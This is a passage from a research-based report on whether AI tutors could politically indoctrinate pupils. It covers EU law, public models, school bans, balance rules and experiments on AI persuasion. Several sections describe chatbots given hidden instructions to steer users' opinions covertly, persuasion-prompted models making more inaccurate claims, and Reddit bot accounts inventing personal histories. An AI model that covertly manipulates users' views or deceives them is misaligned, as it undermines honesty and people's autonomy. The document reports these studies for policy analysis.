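The European Union's AI Act has more legal force, with fines for banned practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including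 those due to age, has the same harm requirement.

A tutor that merely conveys values falls outside these bans. They would be hard to apply even to a tutor that covertly steered pupils' opinions. Hiding the purpose from pupils might well count as a deceptive technique, but a changed opinion about immigration is not obviously a decision, and the Act's preamble describes harm mainly in terms of health and money. The bans would much more clearly cover a tutor that frightened pupils into giving their savings to a political party.

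The Act imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and making human oversight possible. In education, it lists four high-risk uses: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes (including where the results steer a pupil's learning), judging what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Hooshyar and colleagues describe school education as a high-risk domain, which is a common shorthand for this narrower list. An AI tutor that only explains immigration policy and answers questions is not on the list. If it also marks the pupil's answers and uses the marks to choose the next exercise, it probably is, because of the marking rather than the values it conveys.

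These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses. None of the duties requires balance, although the records they require might help a regulator investigate a slanted AI tutor.

### Models that public bodies run

Checking a private company's model from outside is difficult, so some people want public institutions to build one. The best-known example is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Anyone can download the model, and its makers published the training code, the methods and a detailed account of the training text. A canton could run a tutor based on Apertus on its own machines and keep the same version for a whole school year.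 A historian who suspected that the model favoured strikers could examine the training text about strikes.

Apertus has no advertisers or shareholders, and no owner can change the answers of a copy that a school already runs. But its developers still chose its values, writing a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide it on contested questions that draws on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. These traditions are not neutral about strikes. Since a 1937 agreement in the engineering industry, many Swiss unions and employers have preferred arbitration to strikes, so a model that values consensus might favour an employer who offers arbitration. Because Apertus is published openly, people can at least check whether it does.

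Public funding also raises the question of government control again, since a government can threaten to stop paying. Apertus is also much less capable than the best commercial systems, so pupils may use it for the set lesson and ask ChatGPT everything else at home.

### Keeping chatbots out of the classroom

A stricter approach is to ban pupils from using chatbots at school. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Neither ban is limited to political subjects, so both also rule out uses such as getting help with fractions.

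In Britain, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported on 17 November that the education minister Paul Waugh had taken this position after a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots". He was responding to concerns about "potential harm", which could mean many things. Two weeks earlier, Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported the government's concern about products that use game-like features to increase screen time. In Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026), Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exams regulator, called "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential. These concerns are about health, attention and learning, so they do not support the view that chatbots indoctrinate.

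Waugh's statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of British policy unless "chatbots" means general-purpose ones. In March 2026 another minister, Bailey, told Parliament that the government was running AI tutoring trials (*Education*, 2026). The planned tutoring programme is meant to help disadvantaged pupils. Human tutors fear it will lack oversight (Kenney, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, 2026).

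People who fear indoctrination could argue for banning chatbots in schools. The English guidance says that an outside organisation should not present a contested view to pupils who are too young to understand, even with extra teaching, that it is contested. A school cannot guarantee that an AI tutor will follow this rule, because the tutor writes its answers on the spot. That is a fair argument for keeping chatbots away from seven-year-olds. It is weaker for sixteen-year-olds, who will probably ask a chatbot about immigration anyway. If they do so at home, their teachers won't see the answers and their school won't have set the chatbot's instructions.

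### Facts that have only one side

A duty of balance could push tutors into false balance on questions such as whether the climate is warming. A similar issue reached the English courts after the government sent Al Gore's film about climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, to secondary schools in England in 2007. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor, sued under sections 406 and 407. According to the New Law Journal, the film came in a pack with four other short films and a reference to online guidance, and it had already reached schools, so the court could not stop the distribution.

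The judge took "partisan" to mean one-sided and found that the film promoted partisan political views. Its main scientific claims were broadly accurate, but nine statements went beyond mainstream science, including a suggestion that the sea could rise by up to twenty feet in the near future. Schools could show the film if teachers had guidance that pointed out these problems and encouraged discussion. Schools did not have to find a second film denying that humans warm the climate.

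The Department for Education makes the same distinction today. It does not consider climate science a political issue, and schools need not present misinformation for balance. It does consider what to do about climate change political, and teachers should present that question in a balanced way. So the law does not require false balance, but an AI tutor company could easily produce it by writing "always give both sides" into a system prompt.

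The judge in *Dimmock* could decide which facts were settled by comparing the film with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarise the work of thousands of scientists. No body of similar standing exists for immigration and wages, or for most questions in history. On such questions, a regulator would do better to name the experts it relied on than to call the matter settled on its own authority.

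### Teachers with politics of their own

Teachers have their own political views, and some would use the AI tutor's settings to promote them. A teacher who dislikes immigration could upload three articles about its costs and tell the tutor to use nothing else.

The English guidance has no general ban on teachers sharing their opinions, but advises them not to unless they are confident that it will not amount to promoting them, since pupils tend to trust their teachers. A teacher who does share a view should not present it as fact, and should mention that others disagree. Reinhardt thinks that students are rarely interested in what the teacher believes. An AI tutor may make a partisan teacher easier to catch, because the uploaded articles and instructions leave a record, unlike a remark in class.

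Enforcement can also be partisan. In 2018 the Hamburg branch of Alternative für Deutschland, a right-wing party, set up a website where people could report teachers they thought had broken the neutrality rule. Critics said it was meant to intimidate teachers who criticised the party. The Beutelsbach consensus lets teachers discuss a party's policies as long as they present disputed questions as disputed. But a teacher who fears being reported might avoid the subject altogether, and an AI tutor company that fears complaints could do the same in every school that uses its product by blocking the word "immigration".

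### Regulators under pressure

If a regulator is strong enough to correct an AI tutor, political groups have a reason to try to control it. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission applied the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. The journalist Fred Friendly reported in 1976 that Democratic operatives in the Kennedy and Johnson years had organised complaints under it against right-wing radio stations, hoping to make controversial programmes too expensive to broadcast. This could work even if the commission was impartial, because answering complaints cost the stations money.

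Ministers can also interfere more directly. In 2015, Germany's interior ministry temporarily stopped the federal agency for civic education, which it oversees, from distributing a collection of teaching materials called *Economics and Society*. The employers' federation had complained that the collection was hostile to business. Reinhardt mentions the bitter dispute over the collection, in which the Beutelsbach rules were the main point of reference. In England, one commentator in the *New Law Journal* argued that politicians must have sent Gore's film to schools to change pupils' opinions about climate policy. If so, the government was testing the limits of a duty of balance that it was responsible for enforcing.

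Small changes in wording can also matter. In 2020 the English government told schools not to use materials from organisations that wanted to overthrow capitalism, which could have covered some peaceful socialists. The 2022 guidance says "violently overthrow capitalism". Ministers issued both versions without a new Act of Parliament.

Ministers would find it harder to put pressure on a regulator if its leaders had fixed terms, its budget could not be cut at will, and it could appeal to the courts. The regulator should also publish its reasons and test results so that outsiders can see whether it always corrects AI tutors in the same direction. These measures would not stop a determined government with a large majority. Teachers would then be the remaining check, as they were with the old syllabuses, provided that they still taught some lessons themselves and could read what the tutor had told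 their pupils.

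## Do AI systems change political opinions in ordinary use?

Supporters of the four views expect different answers to five questions of fact. The first is whether AI systems change political opinions in ordinary use. It comes first because who sets the values would matter much less if hardly anyone's opinions changed. The others are whether pupils are easier to influence than adults, whether anyone can measure political slant and keep it out of a tutor, how commercial incentives affect AI systems' answers, and what happens when governments influence what AI systems say.

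The answer depends on the kind of influence. A system can openly argue for one side (overt persuasion), have a political lean that nobody asked for (a default slant), as in the strike lesson, or covertly steer its users. Researchers have tested all three on adults, and overt persuasion had by far the largest effects. However, people are unlikely to encounter it unless they start a political argument themselves.

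### When a chatbot openly argues for one side

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. More than 42,000 people took part, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The figure of 76,977 in other accounts counts responses. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants typically moved nine or ten points towards the side the model argued for.

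Talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions about nine points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers did not test whether people had also become closed-minded about their new opinions.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. The researchers randomly assigned them one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than half a point. These results suggest that an AI tutor could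 influence a pupil without knowing much about her, mainly by giving her many facts that favoured one side.

The extra facts were less reliable. When GPT-4o was told to use information to persuade, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other strategies. But the errors do not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model made more false claims when the researchers told it to invent things and was no more persuasive. This is bad news for the strike lesson, because accurate facts chosen from one side would presumably persuade just as well.

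Post-training made more difference than the size of the model. The researchers estimate that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the largest then available would be about 3 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o. Post-training therefore gives developers a powerful tool that outsiders cannot inspect, but a government or political party could build its own version.

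Voters moved less when the subject was a presidential candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in Nature in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they knew it would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive, while opponents moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

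These are points on a scale of preference, so a shift of three points does not mean that 3% of voters changed sides. The effect was at least ten points when the chatbot argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because few people had firm opinions on it. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although all had instructions to stick to facts.

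AI systems can also out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more. Among people who began on the opposite side, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting its position, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

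Coaching narrowed the gap, and the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. But they drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI from almost 300 words nearly at once to about 50 words every minute and a half. A history teacher answering an AI tutor's case for the strikers would have the same disadvantage if she replied in writing. But she would be talking to her pupils face to face, which nobody in these experiments did.

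In a final test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donations were fractions of a pound, so the result may not apply to decisions where people have more to lose.

People may also be easier to persuade when they know they are talking with an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which everyone talked with an AI about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking with another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. A pupil who reasoned this way would not test an AI tutor's argument against her own. But DiGiuseppe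 and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

### A slant that nobody asked for

Nobody is trying to persuade anyone in the strike lesson, so we may learn little about it from experiments on overt persuasion. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a much more similar case in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that called for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some people read Wikipedia's accounts, while others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which was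 instructed to write as a historian and teacher but given no political instructions.

The participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o. The difference is about the same as if one reader in ten had moved one point to the left and the rest had not changed.

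To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such differences by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The difference here was 0.14 SD, less than the 0.2 SD usually called small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.14 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write deliberately slanted versions. The liberal version raised the average to 3.67 and the conservative version lowered it to 3.36. The unrequested slant therefore had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal one. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

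This is decent evidence that a default slant can change opinions, but it has several weaknesses. Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so the result does not show which account was more balanced. The default summary had a detectable effect only in the whole sample, not within any one political group. The researchers tested reactions to just two events, immediately after people had read about them, and GPT-4o is now an old model. They did find that GPT-4o framed many similar events in a liberal way. Whether newer models do the same is a question for researchers who measure slant.

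An unplanned default slant reaches everyone who asks about the strike, including pupils whose school assigned the topic, whereas deliberate persuasion depends on a suitable moment.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

Most people who worry about AI and indoctrination probably have covert steering in mind. The best test of it is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The researchers built a general assistant like ChatGPT, with web search and voice. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for whatever they liked, rather than paying people to discuss politics with it.

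People used the assistant for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group of 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 had the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, and then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion of basic income.

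The researchers chose basic income to give covert steering a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have an interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The hidden instruction told the assistant to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it would seem natural.

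Chances to mention basic income came up less often than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the steered group had seen the assistant mention it. To create more openings, the researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and some suggested topics about money. By the end, the share of the steered group who had seen a mention had risen only to 60%, although participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the steered group's conversations.

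Velez and colleagues measured opinions with three questions about basic income and also treated one question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the imagined vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| How much more users felt it was trying to persuade them, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |

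On a bell curve, the open conversation would move the median person to about the 64th percentile, and the covert steering would move them to the 51st. The effect of covert steering was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in the imagined vote was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no sign that one was building.

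The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the steered group, including people who never heard the assistant argue its side. If we assume the hidden instruction didn't change those people's opinions, we can estimate the average effect on people who did hear the argument by dividing 0.034 SD by their share of the group.

The right share is 51%, not 60%. The 60% includes people who met a mention of basic income that did not argue the assigned side. People with an ordinary assistant could also hear that side argued if they brought the subject up themselves. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned side by 51 percentage points, and 0.034 ÷ 0.51 is about 0.07 SD. (The researchers' own calculation gives 0.068.)

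So reaching everybody would only have doubled the effect, and one open conversation would still have had about five times as much. Most of the gap arose because the message was weak. A typical steered conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. A similar instruction worked much better in a side study that told people to discuss social media, so the instruction was not simply ineffective.

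The comparison may overstate the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If it faded as quickly as the effects in the British experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey that would have settled this, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. The covert effect may have faded too. Among people whose use of the assistant gave it an opening to raise the subject in the last day before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, against 0.087 SD for openings in the last week. The researchers warn that these groups differ in other ways, since they depend on how people used the assistant.

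Compared with the control group, the steered group found the assistant slightly more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in both cases. This gives some support to the developers' argument that they would lose customers if they slanted a chatbot. But the drop in willingness was small, and the steered group trusted the assistant as much as the control group and used it about as often. Participants had also been warned in the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which real users would not be.

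### The case that the fear is overstated

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy. To be persuaded in everyday life, a person must first hear a political argument and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. Outside them, political conversations with AI are fairly rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. People who do raise politics probably follow it closely, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

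The same argument implies that political steering subtle enough to escape notice would change few opinions. If a company makes its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, more users will notice, and some may leave. Outsiders can also compare the chatbot's answers over time. On this view, a company that wanted large effects would have to argue openly, which is easier to regulate.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is much harder. The savings may also be modest. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that a slow loss of trust in institutions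 is a greater danger than swayed elections.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds very little. When one campaign used an AI chatbot to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand voters texted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races.

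The text-message figures are good evidence that people ignore chatbots they did not ask to hear from. The polling comparison is much weaker evidence, because many other things could have helped the Democrats and the effects of AI-made advertisements reveal little about the effects of conversations. Neither example is much like ChatGPT or a school's AI tutor, whose users are already paying attention when it answers a question.

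Linch takes a middle position and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch rates current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and deceiving people. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, partly because researchers have to behave ethically. In one covert and widely criticised study on the forum Reddit, AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, such as being a victim of rape.

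### What the sceptics may be missing

The sceptics' figures on political conversations look less reassuring over a longer period. Anthropic's wider category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for about 5.75% of conversations. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 of that kind in a year. A default slant could affect all 30, even if the AI system never raised a subject unprompted. By contrast, Velez and colleagues tested one policy for eight weeks.

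Small effects on many subjects might add up over several years of schooling, especially if they all leaned the same way. A pupil might use the same tutor for the strike, the welfare state, immigration and the end of the Cold War, and come away with a general outlook that no single lesson had taught. This is the most serious objection to the sceptics, but it is still mostly conjecture. In the basic income experiment, the effect did not build up from week to week, and hearing the argument more often did not make it more persuasive. Other sources could also undo a small effect between lessons. But the experiment repeated one short argument, and nobody has tested a consistent account of forty subjects over several years. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would be easier for auditors to detect, because it would appear in so many answers.

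A determined company could also use stronger methods than a hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and told the assistant to be restrained. A company could use post-training to make the assistant more persuasive, which the British experiments suggest can add several points to the effect of an open argument. Or it could choose slanted sources for the assistant to search, so that its answers accurately summarised one-sided documents. Velez and colleagues accept that either method might have a larger effect than theirs. There is no good estimate of how much larger, because the gains from post-training come from long, open arguments full of facts, and a method that works there might be useless in two discreet sentences.

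Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even an effect as small as the one they found could decide a close election. Suppose a third of voters use the same chatbot, half of those users oppose the candidate it promotes, and steering makes one in a hundred of these opponents switch sides. That would change about 0.17% of the votes and move the margin by about 0.33 percentage points. In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden won Arizona by 0.31 points and Georgia by 0.24. This estimate is on the high side, because it assumes that people's choice of president is as easy to change as their opinion of basic income, and the experiment could not rule out zero effect on votes. It also assumes that no rival chatbot is steering voters the other way.

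The sceptics' main argument, that attention is scarce, applies much better to adults at home than to pupils in a classroom. In the basic income experiment, the assistant had to wait for somebody to mention jobs or taxes, and 40% of people never did. When a school assigns an AI tutor's lesson on a strike, the whole class has to take it, and pupils cannot switch to a competitor if the lesson feels biased. They are more like Shu and colleagues' readers, who had to read whichever account they received, than the voters whose assistant had a hidden instruction. If a school had pupils debate the tutor, they would be in much the same position as the people in the overt persuasion experiments. But those people were adults, so the size of the effect on fourteen-year-olds also depends on whether young people are easier to persuade.

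## Are pupils easier to influence than adults?

Results from adults may not apply to fourteen-year-olds. A school can hold a class's attention for a lesson, return to the topic the following week and test pupils on it. Pupils also know less than adults about most political questions, so an AI tutor's account of a strike may be the only one they have heard.

It is harder to say whether pupils' minds are easier to change than adults'. The social scientists Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in 1989 that Americans changed their political attitudes most between about 18 and 25. But they used surveys of people old enough to vote, so the finding may not apply to schoolchildren. Young people can also resist attempts to influence them. After the First World War, some American states banned German from their schools, and the economist Vasiliki Fouka found that German-Americans who had attended those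 schools as children were more likely to marry other German-Americans.

There is good evidence that schools can change political attitudes, but much less that the same message changes a pupil's views more than an adult's.

### China's new politics textbooks

The best evidence on schools comes from China, where the government rewrote the politics course for senior high schools and introduced it province by province between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had used the old textbooks and some the new ones.

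The government openly wanted the course to shape pupils' beliefs. New sections taught that the state's authority rests on the rule of law, that "orderly" political participation requires the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left alone cause waste and instability. "Election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, while "market economy" fell from 208 appearances to 67.

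Because Chinese provinces switched to the new textbooks in different years, the change between year groups in one province can be compared with the change in another. This separates the textbooks' effect from whatever else changed in China in those years, and from differences in wealth between provinces, which matter because richer provinces tended to switch earlier. In each province, pupils who entered senior high school in one year used the new books for all three years, while those a year ahead used the old ones until the university entrance exam. Suppose average trust in officials rises by 0.3 points between two successive year groups in a province that switched books between them, and by 0.1 points between the same year groups in a province that did not switch. The estimated effect of the textbooks is the difference, 0.2 points.

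This method, called difference in differences, can go wrong if something else affected one year group in a province but not the next. Cantoni and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Attitudes jumped with the first year group to use the new textbooks and had not been moving that way before. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies did not change, so the students had not become more trusting in general. About 94% of them identified the cover of the textbook they should have used according to the rollout dates.

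| Outcome | Shift towards what the government wanted, in SD | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | Yes |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | Yes |
| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
| Seeing officials as public-spirited and bribery as less common | 0.16 | Yes |
| Doubts about unconstrained democracy | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Taking part in politics | 0.08 | No |
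| Feeling Chinese rather than a citizen of the world | 0.07 | No |
| Seeing ethnic minorities as part of one Chinese nation | 0.06 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |

If trust in officials follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The government failed to make students more supportive of environmental protection, perhaps because they saw it as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted. The students' political activity barely changed either, though undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to vote or join organizations.

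These effects lasted longer than most of those in the AI experiments. The students had left school one to four years earlier, and the effects appeared among older students as well as the youngest. Students who followed foreign media held different opinions from the rest, but the new textbooks shifted both groups' opinions by about the same amount. This suggests that outside sources may not cancel out a slanted course.

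The statistical evidence is a little weaker than the sample of 2,000 suggests, because the government assigned textbooks to whole provinces and the students came from only 29 of them. Under a stricter test that accounts for this, only the results on bribery and on China's democracy are significant at the usual 5% level. The result for trust in officials is just above it, at 6.2%. Cantoni and colleagues do not think this changes their conclusions, and the consistent direction of the answers on trust supports them.

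Peking University students are also an unusual group. They did extremely well at school, so they probably absorbed the textbooks better than most pupils, which would make the effects look too large. But they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which would make them harder to persuade. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Only 18.6% of undergraduates answered the survey. When the researchers later questioned 347 who had not, the effects ran in the same direction as in the original survey for eight of the twelve groups of questions.

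Some students may have learned what to say without believing it. The researchers tried to avoid this by writing questions that didn't look like exam questions, and many students were willing to be rude about officials. Around 65% rated their trust in local government at three out of five or lower.

Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can "effectively indoctrinate students", but they use "indoctrinate" more loosely than most of the philosophers do. They measured what students believed, and did not test whether good evidence could still change the students' minds. Some of the change in belief may have come from learning facts, since students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads.

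The study also has no group of adults who took the same course, so it cannot separate the effect of being sixteen from the effect of three years of lessons with an important exam at the end. A developer or ministry that controlled a whole civics course through an AI tutor would have similar advantages, while the accidental slant in a single lesson on strikes has almost none.

### Schooling in other countries

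East Germany's school-entry rule created a similar natural experiment. Children born before 1 June started school in the year they turned six, while those born later in the year started a year later. Among people born between 1973 and 1982, who were of school age when the Berlin Wall fell, those born before the cutoff therefore had an extra year of socialist schooling. In *Teaching Democracy*, Neundorf (2025) compares the two groups, using West Germans to remove any general effect of being born early in the year. In surveys from 1988 to 2018, the extra year lowered support for democracy by 5.8 percentage points.

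That is a surprisingly large effect for one year of school, since some of the children were only seven when the Wall fell. But Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different method. Using a survey from just before reunification, they find that East German schooling substantially reduced support for democratic capitalism, and that how long the effect lasted differed strikingly between men and women.

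Neundorf asks whether such effects come from socialist teaching or from the absence of democratic teaching. The same question would apply to a slanted AI tutor, which could affect pupils by what it leaves out as well as what it tells them.

To compare countries, Neundorf and other researchers built a dataset called Varieties of Indoctrination, or V-Indoc. They asked 760 education experts about political control of schools and the media in 160 countries from 1945 to 2021. One index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures a government's potential to indoctrinate through schools. It combines central control of the curriculum and textbooks, control over teachers (including political hiring and firing), and the effort schools put into political education. In 2021 North Korea scored 0.93 and China 0.87. Norway, one of the world's most democratic countries, scored 0.57, above average.

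The researchers define indoctrination as a government's deliberate effort to raise citizens who support its principles, including democratic ones, so a country can score fairly high by having a national curriculum and taking civics seriously. Norway's score therefore does not mean that its schools indoctrinate anyone in the usual sense. The researchers separately measure whether schools teach children to support democracy or dictatorship. The index is still useful for thinking about AI, because a single national AI tutor would centralise the curriculum and leave teachers less freedom to depart from it. A country that introduced one would probably move up the index even if the tutor's lessons were fair.

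The index measures what governments could do, not whether it works. *Children of the State* comes closer to answering that question by using reforms that required children in 15 European countries to stay in school longer. According to its subtitle, ideological education increases support for autocratic leadership. The study also considers teachers' own convictions and emphasizes the role of personal contact. If a teacher's sincere belief does much to persuade pupils, a chatbot reciting the same material might persuade them less.

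Research from Norway conflicts less with the Chinese study than it seems to. AlphaGalileo's *Young people's attitudes toward democracy are formed outside of school* describes education researcher Thomas Dahl's analysis of 5,687 Norwegian fourteen-year-olds, which found that their backgrounds significantly affected their knowledge and attitudes. If every school in a country teaches much the same thing, differences between pupils will mostly come from their homes, even if the schools have shifted everyone's opinions together. A survey of one year group in one country could not detect that kind of shift, but the Chinese study could because neighbouring year groups used different books.

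### When someone else chooses the topic

The closest evidence on AI comes from a shorter experiment on adults, which Velez and colleagues ran before they tested covert steering on basic income. They randomly assigned 4,423 users of their assistant to one of two versions, each with a different hidden instruction about social media, and then paid them to discuss that subject with it. One instruction was to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them, and favour sources that supported this case. The other was to give both sides roughly equal weight.

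The experiment resembles a school lesson in that someone else chose the topic, participants had a reason to complete the task, and they did not know about the slant. The control group heard a balanced account, so the experiment compares a one-sided lesson with the kind that a duty of balance would require.

The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (SD), about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert steering on basic income. Three weeks later, the groups were still 0.101 SD apart. The gap then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

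People mainly changed their minds about whether social media does harm, and their support for banning under-16s from it hardly changed. The most durable change was in what they thought scientists believe. After eight weeks, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower. A slanted history lesson might similarly change what pupils take to be the accepted facts about strikes but hardly change their opinion of strike laws.

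The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and the experiment covered only one subject. But it suggests that setting the topic removes much of the protection that adults get from ignoring politics. The fading of the effect is reassuring for a single lesson but less so for a course, because a school could return to the subject before the effect had gone and test pupils on it.

### Trust in a friendly chatbot

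Pupils might be easier to influence if they trusted chatbots more than adults do. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested how a chatbot's manner affects trust, using 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, telling her that it cared and was proud of her. In the other, it gave similar advice but said that AI does not have feelings.

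Two-thirds of the children who expressed a preference wanted the friendly chatbot, compared with 53% of parents choosing for their child. The children rated their trust in it at 3.95 out of 5, against 3.64 for the more impersonal one. Younger children tended to trust the friendly chatbot slightly more than older ones did. Children who preferred the friendly chatbot were more anxious and had worse relationships with their families than those who preferred the impersonal one.

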